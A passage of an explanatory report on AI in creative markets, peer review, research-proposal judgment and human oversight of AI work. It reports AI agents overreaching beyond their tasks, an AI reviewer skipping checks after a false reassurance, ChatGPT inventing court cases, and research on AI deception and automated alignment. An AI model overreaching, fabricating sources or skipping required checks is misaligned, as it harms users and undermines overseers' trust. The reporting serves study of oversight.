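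Most of the gap comes from who uses AI. New authors and those whose earlier books sold poorly use it more, and only a little over a third of the gap remains when the researchers compare books by the same author. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the technology improved.

Average quality, measured by use, has fallen, but the number of moderately popular books has risen. Suppose one new cookbook in 10 would suit a particular reader, and 1,000 come out each month. If output triples and the share falls to one in 15, the number of suitable books doubles from 100 to 200 a month. But the reader has to look at 15 books on average to find one, up from 10, so good selection becomes more valuable.

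The increase in new titles improved only the books ranked below the 200 most used in each category and month. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised the benefit readers got from new books, beyond what they paid, by about 7% in 2025. A later version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), calls the gain modest. The gain is small given that output tripled, and it resembles Demirer and colleagues' finding that new app releases surged but use did not.

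Editors have probably had little to do with sorting these books. Neither copyright registrations nor ISBN registrations show a similar surge, which suggests that most of the extra titles are self-published. Readers sort them, unpaid, through purchases and ratings.

### Stock images

On a large stock-image website, AI clearly displaced people's work. In December 2022 the site began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but excluded them from some markets, such as pictures for editorial use. The economists Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam compared the markets that allowed AI with those that didn't. The table shows estimates from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026).

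| Change in markets that allowed AI | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

The size of the boom is uncertain. A year earlier, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reported estimates from the same project of 78% more images and 39% more sales. The estimated fall in artists working without AI changed less, from 23% to 29%. Some of these artists may have switched to AI instead of leaving. The quality figures are weaker evidence than the sales figures because they rest on a model's numerical descriptions of the images, while the sales figures record actual purchases.

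By contrast, book authors who were active before the boom have published more since 2024, and their output of books without AI has held steady. One plausible reason is that readers often look for a particular author, while a business buying a picture for a leaflet rarely cares who made it.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied a major site for anime- and manga-style art, focusing on artists who didn't adopt AI as their main tool. Illustrators posted significantly less after a leading image generator launched. Comic artists were less affected, because the pictures in a comic have to match closely in style, which was hard for the AI of the time. Better image models could make comic artists more vulnerable.

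### Music that few people play

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, as Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning somebody faked plays to collect royalties. If AI tracks had 2% of streams and 85% of those were fake, genuine plays of them would make up 0.3% of all streams.

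This doesn't show that listeners dislike AI music. Deezer removes the tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists, so most listeners never come across them. The two shares also measure different things, because new AI tracks compete for streams with every song already in the catalogue.

Many listeners on other services seem to play AI music without knowing it. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of the roughly 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their library. These are different groups, and one track in a library of hundreds isn't much. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its detection technology to other companies.

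Much of the sorting on Deezer is automatic. A program checks whether a track was made by AI, and if it was, the service stops recommending it. This is an easy substitute for judging quality, but it means that even a great song would not be recommended if AI had made it.

### Deciding what to make

AI can supply ideas as well as finished work. In *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2023) gave some writers access to AI story ideas. Those writers' stories were individually more creative, but also more like one another.

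Something similar happened in the image market. Goldberg reports that AI pictures cluster around a narrow range of characteristics. Artists working without AI moved into niches. On the anime site, Kim and colleagues found that illustrators who faced more AI competition avoided the tags common on AI images and drew characters from a wider range of series. These artists used their choice of what to make to avoid competing directly with AI.

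That is some evidence that people are still better at choosing the subject, but it doesn't show that this advantage will last. A publisher can tell an AI model to avoid popular themes, but it is harder to know which unpopular theme readers would enjoy, and the publisher learns that only after the book comes out.

### Whether choosing has paid better than making

These market studies can't show whether editors and art directors have fared better than writers and illustrators. They count uploads, sales and active sellers, not jobs or earnings, and they don't cover translators or people whose job is to select other people's work. An illustrator who posts fewer pictures online may have lost income or found better-paid work elsewhere. The long fall in proofreaders' employment can't show this either, because proofreaders mostly correct errors and seldom choose between manuscripts.

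Market evidence shows that some makers are worse off, especially those who sell single images to strangers. There is weaker evidence that people paid to select work have benefited. When the supply of books, pictures and songs grew enormously, customers, ratings and recommendation software did most of the additional sorting. AI may let an illustrator submit 30 book covers instead of three, but the book still needs only one. The art director would have more to look through, and the publisher might hire help or just ask for fewer covers.

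An art director can also choose only from the work submitted. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI gave professional illustrators quick early improvements but made further effort less worthwhile. A significant number of them stopped early, giving up some final quality to save time. If the illustrators of all 30 covers do the same, the art director won't get an excellent cover by selecting carefully.

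US copyright law gives companies one reason to have people rework AI drafts rather than only request them. As Reimers and Waldfogel explain, the Copyright Office protects AI output only if a person has contributed enough of the expression, for example by creatively arranging or modifying it. Writing a prompt is not enough. Many writers don't want to rework AI drafts, however. In an open letter, hundreds of authors and other book professionals asked publishers not to replace their staff with AI or "degrade their positions into AI monitors".

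## Research: reviewing papers and choosing between proposals

A journal that receives a psychology paper has to check it for mistakes, much as a manager checks a client report. A laboratory with ten proposals and money for two has a problem more like a publisher's, because it must decide which work is worth doing before anyone has done it. AI is already useful for finding mistakes. It has barely beaten guessing at choosing between proposals from written descriptions alone, but it does very well when it can test its ideas.

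The amount of research to check is growing quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of AI agents to keep making progress on a topic or a whole field, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend over a quarter of that time checking its output.

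### One hundred planted errors

Nobody knows how many mistakes a typical paper contains, so a list of the mistakes an AI reviewer found doesn't show how many it missed. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak therefore planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, with Claude's help, and ran the papers through nine versions of general AI models and two commercial review tools. An AI model then judged which of their comments matched a planted error.

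Some of the errors changed the text and others deleted part of it. In one paper, Litvak removed a statistical step needed in any meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of other studies). In another, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

| System | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
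| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | subscription |
| All eleven systems together | 93 | about 3,640, with duplicates | over $50 |

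All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study before running it) and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. It is similarly difficult to notice that a budget leaves out a contract.

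Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors in each. Its other comments might identify real flaws in the original papers, raise trivial points or be wrong, and Litvak warns that these models do invent errors. Systems that commented more tended to catch more errors. Combining all the systems caught 22 more errors than GPT-5.5 alone but produced about seven times as many comments to read.

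The 71% also depends on how hard Litvak made the errors to find. The AI models found the first set too easily, so Litvak replaced it with a subtler set. A University of Chicago group that planted errors in papers from eight fields got a best result of 71.6%, but the two results are probably this close partly by luck, because each group set its own difficulty. Litvak only spot-checked the errors and the matching, so a few of the 100 may not be real errors.

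Older models do much worse, even on errors that should be easier. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Alharbi had planted 145 errors in 55 of them, each contradicting something else in the same paper. For instance, an abstract might report a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results section gave 2.25. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of the reviews they wrote without seeing any figures described the figures anyway.

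Their overall marks were no more useful. From the text alone, the models gave every group of papers an average of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10, whether the conference had clearly accepted or clearly rejected them. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. These numbers no longer show what AI can do, but they are a fair warning to any journal that uses a cheap model to screen submissions.

### What human reviewers catch

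People miss most planted errors too. In a 1998 trial of whether signing their reviews makes reviewers do better work, Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. The average reviewer mentioned two. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The average reviewer found 2.6 to 3.0 of the errors in each paper (29% to 33%), and training made little difference.

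The human and AI results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that AI is more than twice as good as people at reviewing papers. The human reviewers read reports of medical trials, and the AI models read psychology papers with different errors. Their jobs also differed, since a human reviewer who finds two fatal flaws in a trial can recommend rejection and stop, whereas GPT-5.5 wrote 51 comments on each paper. We don't know how many errors the human reviewers would have found if the journal had asked for 51 comments, or how many GPT-5.5 would have found if limited to five.

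Journals also usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Reviewers probably overlook many of the same things, so the real figure would be lower. A proper comparison would give people and AI the same papers and the same limit on comments, and would have experts check every comment for false alarms.

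Even so, a 30-cent AI review is clearly worth adding to human review. OSVerify found real mistakes in mathematics papers that had already passed review, which supports this. The case for replacing human reviewers is much weaker because nobody has yet counted the false alarms.

### How TASTE's labels were made

A proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so any test of judgment needs a substitute for the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced researchers. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. The model has to predict which proposal in each pair an expert preferred.

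1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals by people and worked out questions that might have led to them. Baig and colleagues discarded the poor questions and added some of their own, which left 45. Opus then wrote three new proposals for each question.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them judged each set of three.
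3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten comparisons.

The filtering was necessary because the experts agreed so little. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, close to a coin toss and well below the 71% agreement among GDPval's professionals. After the discussions, strongly confident judgments matched 68% of the time, but agreement across all levels of confidence was only 49%.

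Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Rereading the proposal can correct a misreading. Settling a disagreement about the facts might take an experiment, and a disagreement about how to weigh the criteria may have no correct answer.

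The 77% estimate for people on the final benchmark therefore applies to unusually clear choices. To get it, the researchers took each proposal's score from one of the two people who hadn't discussed it with the original judge, chosen at random, then checked whether the preferred proposal still scored higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

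### How much 92 pairs can show

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time. The other 18 models' scores went as low as about 41%. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, because the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points. Fable 5 was the only model outside that range, by a small margin.

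One good score is less impressive when many models are tested. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been a roughly even chance that the best scored about 60% or higher. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals.

Fable 5 may have done more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. In a harder version, where it saw and marked one proposal at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%. The 17-point gap with people also looks real, although its size is uncertain. The human estimate comes from 85 pairs, and if we treat the two scores as separate samples, the gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

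Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. On those 18, models often chose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they had been instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 points. An organisation could easily make the same change, but 18 pairs are too few to show how much it would help.

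A laboratory can't assume that a model that carries out tasks well will also choose well between proposals. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance on TASTE.

Models also struggle with the narrower question of whether a proposal's method is sound. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading models on 1,099 real research proposals, using labels based on reviewers' comments, and found that the models rated unsound ideas as sound. For a laboratory, accepting an unsound proposal is worse than rejecting a sound one, because researchers can spend months on it before anyone notices the flaw.

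### Judging ideas by experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgment against experimental results, because a proposal that an expert favors may fail. It gave AI models eight problems from AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code, so a model gained no advantage from being better at programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for AI computing.

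For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt at each problem. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to matching an expert's 40 hours in about 17. The 95% confidence interval was 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but by an uncertain margin. It also cost about one-thirtieth as much as they did.

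The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months. The models' speed at finding a good solution has therefore improved much faster than the quality of their solutions.

This is compatible with the results of TASTE, where Opus 5 and several other leading models did no better than chance, because the two tests involve different tasks. In TASTE a model judges a proposal before any results exist, whereas in TasteVal it receives the problem, runs an experiment, sees the result and chooses again. A poor first choice in TasteVal wastes a few hours of computing, but the result helps the model choose better next time. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and scores that are easy to check, and they acknowledge that this may overstate progress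 in research more generally.

### Judging ideas by what researchers did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the later choices of whole research communities as their standard. They gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

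An AI model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compared the summaries heading by heading. Matches count for more on headings where human papers rarely match each other. A heading's weight is −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper on that heading. The weight is 1 if half of the papers match, and 5 if only one in 32 does.

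Suppose the five weights are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 6, in the order above. A human paper whose type, problem and motivation all match AI proposals, but whose approach and plan don't, scores 5 out of 16, or 31%. The AI agents showed roughly this pattern. They often took up the same problems as people, for similar reasons, but seldom proposed the same approach or plan.

Overall, the agents reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the choice of literature to cite. The human level is low because researchers rarely duplicate one another. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, human papers matched one another by 13.6% on average.

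Like TASTE, IdeaTaste finds that AI falls well short of people, but resemblance is a questionable measure of judgment. An original proposal gets no credit if nobody else had the idea. People writing in 2026 could also react to events and papers that weren't available to the agents, which were limited to the 2025 literature. When agents could see one another's proposals, Llama 4 Scout, an open model from April 2025, scored 6.0% on ideas in machine learning systems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is more than a year newer, scored 2.3%. It is hard to believe that the older model has better judgment. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, so their scores don't show how well the best AI would do.

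Zhong and colleagues anticipated the objection about originality and asked experts to compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The experts' judgments are better evidence than the matching scores, though the experts may share their field's habits and undervalue a direction nobody has tried.

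Citations are another possible standard, with a similar weakness. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, ask models to predict an index of a published paper's value. Citations make up 29.5% of the index and the journal's standing another 15.3%. A model that did well might be good at recognising valuable work or just popular work, and a funder who relied on it could pay for work that is already fashionable.

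### Choosing a question and choosing a method

The tests also give conflicting results on which part of research is hard for AI. IdeaTaste suggests that AI identifies reasonable problems but proposes weak methods. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the reverse in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

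The age and size of the models may explain part of this, since Hall and Myers tested the newest ones. The standards also differ. If an AI model chooses a better method that no human researcher used, that would count against it in IdeaTaste and in its favor with Hall and Myers. For problems, the standard in IdeaTaste is lower, because a model only has to choose one that somebody else is working on, which is much easier than picking a better question than an expert did.

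TasteVal fits the view that AI is better at method than at choosing questions, because it supplies the question and the AI chooses only the experiments. A head of research might reasonably give AI more of the experimental design now and keep the choice of questions. But the evidence for that division is still thin and comes mostly from computer science and one branch of political science.

### AI researchers that beat people's ideas

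AI has already outdone experienced researchers on problems with a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured all ten. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them and used the scores to decide what to try next. They had to improve several safety scores without making the model less capable.

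The agents found methods that worked for all ten. On deception, Anthropic reports that these methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60% would reach 94% instead of 68%. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents hadn't merely learned to pass particular tests.

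The comparison is between the agents' best ideas, which they found by repeated testing, and the average human idea, so it doesn't show that the agents had better judgment than the 28 researchers who contributed ideas. Suppose one idea in 20 works well. Someone who picks a single idea at random has a 5% chance of success, but an agent that tests 50 has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of finding at least one that works. This holds even if the agent is no better than chance at telling good ideas from bad ones in advance, as most models seem to be in TASTE.

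Where a reliable score exists, testing proposals can largely replace judging them, and it can be cheap. In an earlier study, Anthropic had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with a less capable one as its teacher. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap for about $18,000. A laboratory that can run experiments at that price has less need for a senior researcher to choose between proposals, if it trusts the score.

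People still have to choose the score. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls problems like these "number-go-up tasks" and thinks AI could take them over, leaving researchers to decide which numbers matter and to design new measures. Some questions are hard to turn into a number. For example, researchers can't easily measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, because those models don't exist yet.

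A high score on the wrong measure could also mislead the people in charge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a program in which AI agents do the safety research and people use the results to estimate how likely the next model is to be dangerous. It argues that the estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. Suppose the agents run 50 studies that all rely on the same faulty test for deception. Their results would agree, and reviewers who checked each study for mistakes could pass them all. Somebody would have to question the test itself, which is an input check, and nothing in the finished studies would prompt them to do so.

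## Managers and lawyers who sign for work done by AI

A manager who approves a payment, or a lawyer who signs a court filing, is responsible for it. Some companies now have AI do everything up to the signature. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sketches an AI "employee" called Heath Ledger that handles a finance department's invoices. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, drafts a memo on any discrepancies and recommends whether to pay. It can add an invoice to the next payment run by itself, but a human manager must sign before any money is paid.

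How many bad invoices that signature stops depends on how closely the manager still looks.

### Five documents in 20 minutes

Wiles, a professor at Boston University, and three researchers at the consulting firm BCG tested this on 813 managers and executives. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers all got the same budgets, and human resources (HR) managers all got the same job descriptions. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

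Managers in the AI-tool group caught 41% of the errors, and the other two groups' rates were within half a percentage point of that. The label made no detectable difference across the whole sample, and with a margin of error of about four points either way, a large average effect is unlikely. Managers missed nearly six errors in ten whoever they thought had written the drafts, and about 30% of what they flagged wasn't one of the planted errors. The time limit must explain some of this, since it left four minutes per document for anyone who tried to read all five.

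The label did seem to matter to one group, the 23% of managers who said in the initial survey that their company listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. The table shows their results.

| Managers whose companies list AI on their charts | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | about 30% |
| Overall accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review when it could cost them | 50% | about 72% |
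| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

The F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught, R, with the share of flags that were right, P, as 2PR/(P + R), fell by 16%, and requests for further review rose by 44%. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the July 2026 version of the paper, describes the 16% as a fall in error detection. In the March version, which has the full tables, the 16% is the fall in the F1 score, and the fall in errors caught is 7 points out of 37, or about 19%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) both put the fall in errors caught at 18% without mentioning that it applies to a minority of the managers.

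The subgroup result needs a replication before anyone relies on it. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's public registration, lists the three labels and the outcomes but not organization charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public. The subgroup was also small. If it made up 23% of the managers who submitted reviews, only about 55 of its members saw each label. Wiles and colleagues also split the sample by AI use, industry and company size, and none of those splits produced the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the charts are merely a sign of a large or enthusiastic company.

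Wiles's explanation is that people treat a mistake in their own spreadsheet as their own fault, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made the mistake. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company where something like this already happens. It has an AI agent called Kevin, and when there are errors, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for another review were "kicking it down the road", but the paper's appendix suggests that asking was often the right choice. A manager who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more, and the average manager in the subgroup caught well under half. Those told about an AI employee made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often. They seem to have known that they had checked badly.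 In a real company, though, the second reviewer may be as overloaded as the programmers who review AI-written code.

### When checking less is sensible

A careful person also checks less as AI improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when a check is worth the time. For example, a one-page brief with nine figures takes 27 minutes to check, at 3 minutes per figure. If a wrong figure reaches the client, fixing it takes ten hours, or 600 minutes. If 10% of the AI's briefs contain a wrong figure, skipping the check leads to an average of 60 minutes of fixing per brief, so the check is worth doing. If 2% do, the average is 12 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. The break-even error rate is 27/600, or 4.5%.

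Lijo also has a more general model, in which the checker can stop at any point. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The best checking time is then

V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, c is the time lost when an error gets through, and R is the time needed to repair one that is caught. When q is below q†, checking isn't worth starting. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, which makes q† about 0.85%.

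| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The AI is 30 times more reliable in the third row than in the first, but the same share of drafts goes out wrong because the worker uses the whole improvement to save time. A checker who catches only 15% of errors may therefore be doing what the company should want. A low detection rate doesn't prove negligence unless you also know how common and how costly the errors are.

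The result assumes that the worker knows the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI is wrong ten times as often as the worker believes, the times for each step are the same as before, and the error rate is high enough that the worker still checks a little. Each task then looks about 12 minutes faster but takes 33.5 minutes longer once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. If the worker instead thinks the AI is wrong ten times as often as it really is, the loss is only about 7 minutes, so someone who is unsure should lean towards distrust.

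A manager who expects to bear only a quarter of those 600 minutes has less reason to check, just as the consultancy gained by skipping checks because its clients bore most of the damage. Checking all nine figures would then be worthwhile only if the error rate were above 18%.

### An AI reviewer that trusted too much

Lijo tested these ideas on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs from company filings, Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, reviewed them. In the instructions, Lijo told the reviewer the cost of looking up a figure, the cost of missing an error and the drafter's error rate.

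When the stated rate was true, the reviewer roughly followed the arithmetic. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of them, and from 10% upwards it always checked every figure. It hardly ever checked only a few, although in another part of the experiment a single look-up caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs did when the reviewer knew the true rate. With checking time and errors valued as stated, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the failure came from lack of effort rather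 than poor judgment. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer remarked that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested only one reviewer model, and it doesn't show how managers behave, since nobody tells them the costs in advance. It is more directly relevant to companies that use one AI model to check another, because a false reassurance in the instructions was enough to stop the model from checking.

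A company can measure the error rate for itself, but only by checking briefs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4.5% of briefs contain an error, it would have to check about 67 and find no errors. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so at these prices Lijo could have skipped the review, but nobody could have known that without checking them.

### Approving by habit

People who approve the same kind of request all day may stop weighing the consequences. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask users before running a command or changing a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

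According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so a perfect checker might approve just as many. A test with dangerous commands is much more informative than this approval rate. The software blog Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an AI classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat.

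In August 2026 Anthropic made the AI check the default on several of its subscription plans. The company benefits when its agents run for longer without interruption, so an independent test would be welcome, but the gap between people's results and the classifier's is too wide for a modest bias to explain. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that people can't safely approve endless commands, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous ones. Having a person check as well would help only a little. If people's misses were unrelated to the classifier's, people would block about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, and they would have to read all the safe ones too.

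The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual commands. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. Either way, people seem to veto what the agent should do more often than how it does it, which makes their review closer to an input check.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided whether to allow AI agents' actions, some of which went beyond the task. When people had to approve actions as they came up, they allowed 96 of 238 overreaching ones, or 40%. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. A manager who writes a policy to avoid approving each request has to foresee what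 the agent might do, which is evidently hard.

Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when rushed. Some gave up because the agent showed them too much information. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may only reflect habit or a deadline. A company that widens an agent's powers because managers have always approved its work could be making that mistake.

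### Bainbridge and the skills of the overseer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator to do what they couldn't automate, including watching the system and taking over when it fails.

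Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both monitoring and taking over. Even a motivated person can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a current understanding of what the process is doing, which operators build by running it. Operators also take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

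Bainbridge also noticed that the early automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. Frey's warning about junior lawyers and analysts is the same argument applied to office work. It applies to senior staff too. A finance manager who last built a budget five years ago may no longer think to ask which month's payroll the figures came from.

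The comparison with a control room is imperfect. An office manager seldom has to act within seconds, and can reopen the files, ask a colleague or use a second AI model. But mistakes in an office are also harder to notice, because no alarm goes off when a payroll figure is outdated, as one would if a plant overheated.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who oversee AI rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without it. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This signal is ambiguous because in Lijo's model a sensible reviewer also spends less time as the AI improves. Planting known errors, as Wiles and colleagues did, would show more directly whether reviewers can still find them. Practice and planted errors both take paid time that AI was supposed to save, so companies will be tempted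 to skip them.

### Court cases that never happened

Lawyers are a good test of whether people check work when checking is easy. A lawyer can find out whether a cited case exists in a minute or two using a legal database, and one who cites an invented case can expect the other side to notice.

The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca*, which concerned a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for research, and the filing cited cases that didn't exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed. LoDuca hadn't read any of the cases and trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. After the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, the two lawyers submitted the supposed judicial opinions, which ChatGPT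 had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

The fine didn't end the practice. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. By November 2025 it had passed 500 entries and was growing by several a day. At even two a day since then, it would now have well over 1,000. Many of the entries concern people who represented themselves, so the total overstates the number of careless lawyers. It also leaves out every invented case that no court noticed. Since nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, the database can't show what share of lawyers skip the check.

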